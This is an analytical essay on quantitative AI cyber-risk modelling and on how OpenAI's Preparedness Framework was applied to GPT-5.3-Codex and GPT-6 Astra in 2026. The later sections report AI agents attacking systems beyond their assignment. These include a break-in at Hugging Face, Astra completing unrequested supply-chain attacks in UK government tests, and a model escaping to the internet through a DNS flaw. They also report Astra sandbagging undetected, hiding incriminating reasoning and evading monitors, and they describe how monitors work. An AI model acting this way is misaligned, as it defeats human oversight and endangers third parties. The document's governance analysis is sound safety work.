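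*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, sets out four steps for getting from a general limit on harm to the mitigations it requires. The developer works out how the attack it has modelled relates to the broader category of harm, translates the general limit into a limit for that attack, calculates how much mitigation is needed to stay below it, and measures whether its actual mitigations achieve that. If a government tolerated \$1 billion a year of added loss from all AI-assisted cybercrime, and the attack in the example accounted for a tenth of that loss, the limit for that attack would be \$100 million a year.

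For safeguards such as refusals and account bans, the last step could be to measure what share of attackers get the agent's help anyway. If all attackers were alike, the acceptable share would be one in three in the first version of the example and one in eight in the version with doubled attempts. But attackers who get around safeguards are probably more skilled than those who give up, so blocking two thirds of attackers may remove much less than two thirds of the loss.

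### Bayesian networks

Multiplying a few fixed numbers is easy to follow, but it leaves out how the factors affect each other and how the numbers should change with new evidence. In their January 2026 white paper, Jackson and colleagues propose calculating cyber thresholds with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities.

Each variable is a node with a set of possible states whose probabilities add up to one. A node for the quality of an agent's phishing messages might have the states "expert" and "ordinary". Arrows, called edges, run from a node to the nodes it influences. A node with no incoming arrows starts with a prior probability, an estimate made before the new evidence. Every other node has conditional probabilities, which give the chance of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that feed into it.

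Suppose specialists start with a 40% chance that an agent writes expert-level phishing messages. An arrow leads from message quality to whether an employee clicks. For the conditional probabilities, the network can use an experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, in which messages from a fully automated system got clicks from 54% of recipients, about the same as messages by human experts, while ordinary phishing got 12%. The overall chance of a click is then

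$$0.4 \times 0.54 + 0.6 \times 0.12 = 0.288$$

Testers now give the agent a writing exercise. Assume that an expert-level agent passes it 90% of the time and an ordinary one 20% of the time. The agent passes. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it is expert-level:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = 0.75$$

The chance of a click rises from 28.8% to 43.5%. All the numbers except the two click rates are invented. But a large network updates the same way, with one test result changing every connected node.

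Defences can be nodes too. In the same experiment, an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If a company's filter did that well against this agent, only about 1.2% of the agent's messages would get through and lead to a click. A capability threshold for persuasive writing would not account for whether potential victims had such a filter.

Evidence can also gradually replace an expert's guess. Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting the expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observed cases. In the simplest version, an estimate of 20% with a weight of ten cases counts as two successes in ten. If researchers then observe three successes in thirty cases, the combined estimate is five in forty, or 12.5%.

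The white paper's case study applies this method to phishing. It begins with a sample threshold, which a model crosses if its capabilities change attackers' methods so much that they outpace defences or dramatically change the threat landscape. Jackson and colleagues narrow this to social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information) and then to phishing. They gather evidence on how AI affects the realism of messages and the targeting, automation and volume of attacks, and on countermeasures to each. An illustrative diagram links variables such as "AI Linguistic Mastery" and "Technical Email Filtering" to whether an employee opens a malicious email.

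They built only toy networks and did not calculate a threshold. They found that enough published information exists to start, but that extracting and combining it would take a lot of work. They also found no standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities, which is a serious gap. A developer can run the writing exercise but may have little basis for saying that an ordinary agent would pass 20% of the time rather than 50%. If the rate were 50%, a pass would raise the probability of expert quality only from 40% to about 55%.

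An industry group counted 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025, a rise of 311%. The first count predates ChatGPT by more than two years, so the figures cannot show how much of the increase came from AI. Setting a value for a node such as "increase in volume due to AI" requires an estimate of how many attacks there would have been without AI.

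A network can help a developer decide what to study even if its final number is unreliable. The developer can change one probability at a time to find which factor affects the result most, or work backwards from a bad outcome to its most likely causes. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the final node could have states from "Low" to "Intolerable", but they leave open how high the probability of "Intolerable" must be before a developer restricts a model, so someone still has to choose that threshold.

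### Nine models of AI-assisted attacks

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) puts numbers into networks of this kind. It estimates the expected annual loss, in dollars, from each of nine models of attacks. It uses the formula above, but calculates the number of attempts as the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes per year.

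They chose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, then keeping the combinations that were historically common, realistic and likely to change with AI. They described attackers using a scale from the research institute RAND, which runs from OC1 (amateur hackers) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states).

| Attacker | Attack | Expected loss with late-2025 AI, compared with no AI |
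|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Higher, with the largest rise of the nine |
| OC2 | Data theft with purchased passwords | Higher |
| OC2 | Stealing access to networks and selling it | Higher |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small firms | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Higher |
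| OC4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage against governments and defence firms | Lower |

For each scenario, SaferAI first used incident data, case studies and an expert reviewer to estimate the loss if attackers got no real help from AI. This baseline stays fixed as models improve. SaferAI then had to estimate how every factor changes as AI improves, for which there was hardly any data.

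The usual substitute is expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical estimates from specialists. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study from the same group, notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses this method to estimate the risks of power plants. For the new study, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasoning in a workshop led by experienced forecasters and estimated again.

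The questions link benchmark scores to attacks. SaferAI ranked the tasks within each of two benchmarks by difficulty. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws. An expert might then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI model is to succeed at a given step of the attack, if a particular task is the hardest the model can reliably solve. The estimates for five tasks of increasing difficulty give a rough curve from benchmark score to probability of success. A developer could use this curve to find the hardest task a model may solve before the expected loss passes the limit, and set that task as its threshold.

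This takes a lot of experts' time. The small-firm ransomware model has ten factors, so each expert made 50 estimates and then revised them. The nine experts therefore covered only that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers.

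To combine the estimates, SaferAI ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and calculates the loss. The resulting spread of possible losses reflects both how unsure each expert is and how much the experts disagree.

Expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of October 2025, and was even higher with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained the increases, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. AI did not consistently help novices more than experts, or the reverse, which is a problem for cyber thresholds that count only help to low-skilled attackers.

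The two decreases are less informative. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of that time would hinder top-level spies. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average when the baseline includes a few very large values. So the apparent fall in espionage losses is partly an artefact of how the AI model's estimates represent uncertainty.

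Phishing had the largest increase, but neither Cybench nor BountyBench measures how well a model deceives people. SaferAI assumed that a model's success at hacking puzzles and at tasks involving software flaws is some evidence of its other abilities. That is plausible, but a threshold for phishing should be based on tests of phishing.

Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first. SaferAI has shown that a developer could calculate a threshold this way, but its own numbers are not yet suitable for setting one.

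### How much the numbers can bear

The most obvious problem is the lack of data. Attackers reveal little, and mostly about their successes, but calculating a success rate also requires counting failures. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Jackson and colleagues add that security companies, a major source of figures, may exaggerate threats to sell their products.

Experts can fill the gaps with judgement, but their estimates differ widely. SaferAI's experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement over quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable models, which are the most important ones for a threshold to catch. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average did not reliably give wider ranges.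 One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it.

Human and simulated experts differed even more when SaferAI compared them on small-firm ransomware. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The formula multiplies three of these quantities, so if each were 70% lower, the product would be about 37 times smaller. In practice, the humans' estimates of the total increase were in some cases more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. A developer could probably get a threshold that suits its plans by choosing which group to ask.

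Errors also multiply, so if an expert overestimates each of ten factors by 20%, the result is about six times too high. Splitting an attack into more steps makes each step easier to judge, but Murray and colleagues warn in their methodology paper that experts may then imagine different versions of the attack, so that the combined estimate doesn't describe any realistic case. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers can succeed only by the routes in the model, which tends to make the risk look smaller.

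One test suggests the estimates are better than random guesses. SaferAI sent an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, after changing three of them and their explanations to see whether he would notice bad numbers. He objected to all three. This is weak evidence that the other nine were right, because there was only one reviewer and the test shows only that he noticed altered values.

Rare, very large losses are harder to deal with. Suppose the agent in the invented example also creates a 1% chance each year of an attack that costs \$30 billion. This adds \$300 million to the expected annual loss, as much as the rise from 2% to 5% in ordinary attacks. Yet in most decades no such attack would happen, and the estimate would look far too high when compared with the records. A steady loss of \$300 million a year also has the same expected value as a 1% annual chance of losing \$30 billion, although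 an economy can absorb the steady loss much more easily.

SaferAI's models probably underestimate such losses. The experts gave ranges for the average damage, not for the worst single attack, and the curves SaferAI fitted to those ranges assign zero probability to values above a fixed limit. Both SaferAI papers recommend modelling extreme losses separately. A threshold could then have two parts, such as a limit of \$100 million on added expected loss and a limit of one in a thousand on the yearly chance of a loss above \$10 billion.

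Money is also an incomplete measure of harm. SaferAI counted only economic damage, for consistency, although an attack on a power grid or hospital can kill people. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the safety standard that Ziosi and colleagues follow, defines risk in terms of harm to people. A developer that sets its limit in dollars has to put a price on deaths or set a separate limit for them.

Attackers and defenders also react to each other. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to both lock and steal its victims' data but increasingly only steals it. A model that treats locking as a necessary step would not fit such an attack. SaferAI's models leave out most of what defenders might do with AI, because SaferAI expects attackers to adopt it faster, so the models may overstate losses once defenders catch up. They also do not let the number of attackers depend on the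 chance of success. Criminals are likely to be drawn to attacks that have started working, so this omission can make the estimated losses too low.

The method does not work well for entirely new attacks. If amateurs never attack uranium plants today, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying it by any amount of uplift still gives zero. The developer would have to estimate the new number of attempts without any past attempts to go on.

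A figure such as "\$312 million of added loss" would therefore be falsely precise. A company might also trust the figure more than the same judgement expressed in words, because it comes from a simulation.

But qualitative thresholds depend on the same guesses. A developer that decides an agent provides no "significant uplift" has implicitly judged how many people will attack, how often they will succeed and how much damage they will do. If it hasn't thought about the number of attempts, it has in effect assumed that number won't change. Writing the assumptions down lets a critic object to a particular one. In the invented example, someone who believes that agents will double the number of attempts can show that mitigations must remove 87.5% of the added loss instead of two thirds.

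Murray and colleagues also argue that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses stay flat, analysts know that they should review it, whereas almost any result could fit a prediction of "significant" damage. This is true, but flat losses wouldn't necessarily mean that the estimate was wrong. SaferAI's estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted access to an AI model, so losses might also stay flat because safeguards worked or defenders improved. To find the cause, analysts would also need data on access and defences.

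This reply justifies making the calculation, but not basing the decision on the central estimate alone. The calculation is most convincing when its conclusion holds under a wide range of assumptions. If an agent stays below the limit even when attempts double and the most pessimistic expert is right, a developer can have some confidence in releasing it. If the result depends on which expert's estimate is used, the developer doesn't know whether the agent is below the limit.

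No calculation can supply the limit itself. Jackson and colleagues describe defining "intolerable" risk as a societal question rather than a statistical one. A developer that sets the limit at \$100 million is deciding how much other people may lose. Most of the people who would suffer from cyberattacks have no say in whether a model is released, and public pressure on those who do can take a long time to have an effect.

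### Safety margins

A safety margin is a gap between the limit and the point at which the developer has to act, in case the estimate is too low. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for one.

In the first version of the example, with 200 attempts, the limit of \$100 million in added loss corresponds to a success rate of 3%. If the developer thinks its estimates of added loss could be too low by a factor of two, it should act when the estimate reaches \$50 million, which corresponds to a success rate of 2.5%. The margin should apply to the added loss because halving the success rate would give 1.5%, which is below the rate without the agent.

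If the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, as the gap between SaferAI's human and simulated experts suggests, the developer would have to act at \$10 million, or 2.1%. Telling 2.1% apart from 2% with reasonable confidence would take about 300,000 trial attacks with the agent and as many without it. The method then cannot produce a usable threshold, and the developer needs better evidence or a cruder rule, such as requiring strong safeguards for any agent that can complete the attack at all.

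A developer can also build in a margin by comparing the limit with the pessimistic end of a range. Suppose testers estimate a success rate of 2.6%, with a plausible range from 2.2% to 3.5%. The added loss would be \$60 million at the best estimate, which is acceptable, but \$150 million at the top of the range, so the agent fails. If more testing narrowed the range to between 2.4% and 2.9%, the highest plausible loss would fall to \$90 million and the agent would pass. This gives the developer a reason to test more, whereas a rule based on the best estimate lets an agent pass on poor evidence.

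The same applies to mitigations. If safeguards must remove two thirds of the added loss, and testers estimate that they remove 75% but that the true figure could be as low as 60%, the safeguards are not yet good enough.

The developer should usually apply the safety margin once, to the final result. If an analyst doubles the attempts, the success rate and the loss per attack to be cautious, the result is eight times the best estimate, and readers may not realise how much of it is margin. Simulations help because analysts can enter the range they actually believe for each factor, then choose how pessimistic a result to use.

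A margin also has to allow for improvement between tests. If the developer tests every six months, and better tools have been adding half a percentage point to the success rate between tests, an agent at 2.6% today could exceed the 3% limit before the next test. Acting at 2.5% leaves just enough time. Jackson and colleagues suggest using a network to set sub-thresholds below the red line. Reaching the first could require more frequent tests, and reaching the next could require restricted access.

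Wider margins delay useful agents and keep some tools from people who defend networks. They also cannot compensate for an attack missing from the model. The developer should set the margin, like the limit itself, before seeing the test results, and should explain which errors the margin is meant to cover.

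## OpenAI's cyber thresholds applied to GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI describes its cyber thresholds in words rather than calculating them from a tolerated loss, and people inside the company judge whether a model has reached them. In 2026 it applied both of its levels, High and Critical, to real models for the first time. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February, as having High cyber capability, and in September it rated GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, as Critical. Critics said that OpenAI had skipped a mitigation its policy required for GPT-5.3-Codex. When OpenAI released Astra, its published policy had no finished standard for Critical models.

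### What the Preparedness Framework requires

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, applied to both models. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that cost \$30 billion would fall well short of that level of damage, although OpenAI says its wider safety measures also address smaller harms.

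OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's. As at Meta, there must be a plausible causal path to the harm, and the harm must be severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Fifth, evaluators must be able to measure the capability involved. Three areas meet the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

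OpenAI also keeps a list of Research Categories, abilities it studies but has not yet set thresholds for. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. Another is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The framework contains only "potential" responses to these abilities, which include much of what makes an agent hard to supervise.

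The two cyber levels lead to different requirements.

| Stage | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Security controls at the High standard | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls at a Critical standard |
| Large-scale internal use | Safeguards against misalignment at the High standard | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm, whatever the plans for release |
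| External release | Safeguards against misuse at the High standard | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm |

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests with warning levels set in advance. The testers use the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for closer study, such as red-teaming (test attacks) by human experts. The group relies on "holistic judgment" rather than on any score alone.

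The group also reviews a report that matches each route to severe harm with safeguards and estimates the risk that remains, but the group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, decides and can do so without the group, although the company's board can reverse the decision. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the group.

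OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced this version of the framework, promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The framework lists useful things to measure, such as how much effort red-teamers need to break a safeguard and how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's refusals), but it doesn't set a passing score for any of them.

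### GPT-5.3-Codex and the autonomy condition

Under OpenAI's framework, staff should start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported for Bloomberg that by December 2025 the company was planning as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI then treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution.

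Under a precautionary designation, OpenAI applies a level's mitigations without having shown that the model belongs at that level. One reason to do this is that OpenAI regards a single round of testing as only a lower bound on what a model can do. But "treated as High" is not quite a finding that the model is High, so it is somewhat unclear which obligations follow.

Critics, including the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards that High cyber capability required. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were required only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) describes both positions.

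Both sides can cite the framework's entry for High cyber capability, which lists risks in one cell and safeguards in another. The safeguards cell requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" are in the risks cell, where they introduce the danger that a model with long-range autonomy could get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, and so undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.

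OpenAI's reading has some support. A safeguard is supposed to address a risk, and the only risk in that entry that clearly involves misalignment depends on autonomy. The list of Research Categories also seems to support this reading, because its potential response to long-range autonomy is a misalignment report for any model that is also High or Critical in a tracked area. That response would look redundant if High cyber capability were enough on its own to trigger a misalignment requirement. But it would still matter for models that are High in biology or self-improvement, since neither area has a misalignment requirement at that level.

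The appendix on misalignment supports the critics. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show a model is safe. If only models with long-range autonomy needed the safeguards, OpenAI could never use this claim, because it would be false for every model that needed them. The more natural reading is that OpenAI must always make an argument about misalignment for a High cyber model in large-scale internal use, and that lack of autonomy is one acceptable argument.

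The table shows when the safeguards are due under each reading, for a model with High cyber capability in large-scale internal use.

| Evidence about long-range autonomy | If High cyber capability is enough | If autonomy is also necessary |
|---|---|---|
| The model has it | Due | Due |
| Nobody has settled the question | Due | Not due, unless OpenAI takes the same precaution as for cyber capability |
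| The model lacks it | Due, but OpenAI can meet the requirement by showing this | Not due |

The readings differ most when nobody knows how autonomous a model is, which is likely to be common with new agents. OpenAI was unsure of GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber capability and made the cautious assumption, but its reply about autonomy relied on what the model had not demonstrated. If OpenAI had asked whether it could rule out each ability, it might have had to apply the safeguards even under its own reading.

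OpenAI may have had good evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. However, in its framework OpenAI commits to publishing evaluations only for tracked areas, and autonomy is not one of them. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed this out in April 2025, ten months before the dispute. Its summary said that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, and a note added that they might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI could have settled the question by adding a few words to the safeguards cell to say whether High cyber capability alone was enough.

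The framework's examples of the mitigations at stake include human approval of an agent's actions, a record of those actions that nobody can edit, and limits on passwords and internet access. A company's own coding agents may need these more than its customers' agents do, because they work close to the code and computers the company uses to build its next model.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, which made the autonomy question harder to avoid. Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy". If he is right, the safeguards would now be required even on OpenAI's reading.

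### How Astra came to be rated Critical

Several experts also told Nolan that the models in the July attack looked Critical. Johnson thought a plain reading of the framework supported this but could be disputed. One route to Critical requires zero-day exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in that attack were serious enough. The threshold might require a more severe exploit, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating and said a review was under way.

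Two weeks later, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached Critical capability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 7 August 2026). It rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model then on release and one of those in the July attack, as High. The evidence about Astra came from a few days of internal evaluations and from expert assessments. OpenAI published no scores, so outsiders could not check the judgement, but it takes much less evidence to say that Critical capability cannot be ruled out than to say that a model has it.

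OpenAI then introduced stricter controls for Astra, including isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and better protection of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. It also began monitoring every agentic use of the model, including training. The monitors read the reasoning Astra writes out before acting (its chain of thought) and alert security staff to risky behaviour.

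The partial pause was less than the full halt listed for the Critical level. It is defensible because, under the framework, OpenAI needs additional safeguards when it forecasts that a model will reach Critical, and the halt applies once a model has reached it. However, OpenAI had responded to similar doubts about GPT-5.3-Codex by treating it as High. If it had likewise treated Astra as Critical, it would have needed either a Critical standard for safeguards or a halt.

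On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail about the slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work there first.

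The cyber threshold caused only part of this. OpenAI later said it had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack to make its systems more secure. The finding of 7 August led more directly to the strictest security rules for Astra and to a wider monitoring rule. OpenAI already required its new monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or evaluations. For Astra, it extended the rule to all tool use.

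The monitoring starts with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's reasoning and actions for problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

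This rule is clearer than most of the framework because it specifies what happens when people are unsure. But an agent that can attack a network could do a lot in half an hour.

The same post announced that OpenAI would revise the framework because it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The current version focuses on models OpenAI plans to release, but several of the new safeguards apply during training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the framework dated from 2023. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, a claim OpenAI denied.

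By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to rate Astra as Critical. *Path to Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI also built a test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.

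The expert-led tests were closer to the threshold. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full administrative control. That is close to the more severe kind of exploit that Johnson had thought the threshold might require.

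The published evidence doesn't quite match the wording of the threshold, though. A model can reach Critical by developing zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI gave detailed results for only a browser and an operating system. It also didn't say which of its two Critical definitions Astra had met. Its summary referred to attacks without a person "guiding each step", which is a little weaker than the framework's "without human intervention".

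OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published. It had some reason not to exaggerate, because a Critical rating brings extra work and delay, but the rating also advertises the model's power. If OpenAI stretched the definition, it did so to be more cautious.

### Safeguards and the staged release

In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier, once its new security requirements were in place. OpenAI considered that Astra could cause severe harm either under a malicious user's direction or by taking unauthorized actions on its own. The risk of unauthorized actions exists during development as well as after release.

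To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably and added classifiers and account monitoring as backups. On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who made twenty independent attempts would still have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer ($1-0.915^{20}$). Real attempts are not independent, and the other layers may catch some of them. The calculation mainly shows why OpenAI also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

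To address misalignment, OpenAI tested whether Astra would respect limits. In a simulation of the hacking evaluation from the July attack, testers gave models very hard tasks and left openings to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. In another test, where an automatic reviewer had just blocked an agent's action, Astra never tried to get around the block. OpenAI also monitors the released model and can stop activity that looks unauthorized. In ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, users may have to review a task before it continues, while a task run through the API, the interface for developers, stops.

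OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme would get it first, followed within days by paying ChatGPT customers and developers. OpenAI separately restricted the model's cyber functions. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the standard release refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, including writing proof-of-concept exploits. A small group of testers got wider access to cyber functions, which OpenAI planned to extend to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

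The restrictions also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate security work, and that it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. These tests measured what Astra can do when told to, not how it usually behaves. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

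Even so, a safeguard that depends on reading a model's reasoning weakens as the model gets better at hiding it. If a High or Critical model can undermine safeguards, the framework's potential response is a safety argument that holds despite that ability. OpenAI's overview relies mainly on evidence that Astra is well aligned, and adds that auditors need methods beyond reading its chain of thought. Undetected sandbagging also weakens capability tests. This matters less for Astra's cyber rating, already at the top level, than for biology and self-improvement, where a model that underperformed could wrongly appear to be below a threshold.

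The way customers use Astra has also changed since its release. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. The framework calls for a new assessment when a significant change in deployment makes the earlier reports no longer applicable. Running Astra as an always-on agent could be such a change, even if the model is the same.

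### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Later in September the UK AI Security Institute published a result that seems to conflict with OpenAI's alignment tests. The Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, without being asked, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that compromises software other people rely on) against targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

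OpenAI had found Astra much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack systems it shouldn't, while the Institute found that Astra completed attacks more than four times as often. Both results could be correct, because OpenAI counted attempts, and completing an attack takes skill as well as a tendency to try. For example, if GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 63% of the Institute's runs and succeeded in a tenth of those, it would complete an attack in 6.3% of runs. Astra could reach 29.2% by trying in fewer than a third of runs and almost always succeeding.

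These attempt rates are invented, and other explanations are possible. OpenAI designed its test around a known incident and trained Astra to respect restrictions, so the model may have learned to avoid that sort of shortcut but not others. The pre-release version may also have behaved differently from the one customers received.

The Institute's result is evidence of how Astra behaves without one of its main safeguards. It suggests that alignment alone is not enough to keep Astra within its assignment. This matters for OpenAI's own research environments and for anyone who uses the model with weaker restrictions. It also makes it more important that the monitoring works.

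But the 29.2% figure does not measure how often the released system attacks outsiders. The public version has the cyber classifiers switched on and a monitor that can stop unauthorized actions, and most customers' tasks probably offer fewer chances for an attack than the Institute's simulation did. To estimate the residual risk, testers would have to repeat the experiment with all the safeguards running. If those safeguards stopped 90% of the attacks, about 3% of runs would still end in an attack. That would be too many for a widely used agent if ordinary tasks offered the same opportunities.

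OpenAI's containment also failed after the designation. On 20 September, a research model in training got limited internet access through a flaw in how OpenAI had set up DNS, the system that turns web addresses into network locations. In August, OpenAI had announced network controls meant to prevent a single compromise from giving a model this kind of access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The response was stronger than the partial pause of 7 August, although an incident prompted it rather than a new capability rating.

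### The framework OpenAI expected to update first

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". However, it rated Astra as Critical and released it under that same version.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by the end of November 2026. Its *Safety* news page listed other posts in early November, including one on GPT-6 Cyber, but no new framework. OpenAI (2026) issued a Frontier Governance Framework in May, but it explains how the company meets new legal requirements and describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

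It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its policy. "We expect" is a prediction, and the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls at a Critical standard. OpenAI could argue that the requirements it adopted in August were that standard, and the framework doesn't require it to publish the standard before work resumes. But OpenAI's posts describe what it did for Astra without setting out what any Critical model would need, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra met a standard fixed beforehand or OpenAI decided that what it had built was enough.

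On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. Such a requirement would move the decision much earlier than under version 2, which requires its main safety reports before deployment.

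In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. The Future of Life Institute had already advised OpenAI in July to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad use rather than afterwards. During research, models now train without live internet access. OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The decision suggests that these standards have some effect, but OpenAI has not yet published them in a framework that outsiders could use to check the decision.

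InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also want industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with developers showing that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The standard for safeguards would then have to exist first, which was not the case with Astra. For the first limit, OpenAI suggests criteria based on how well people can monitor a model, an ability that had declined with Astra.

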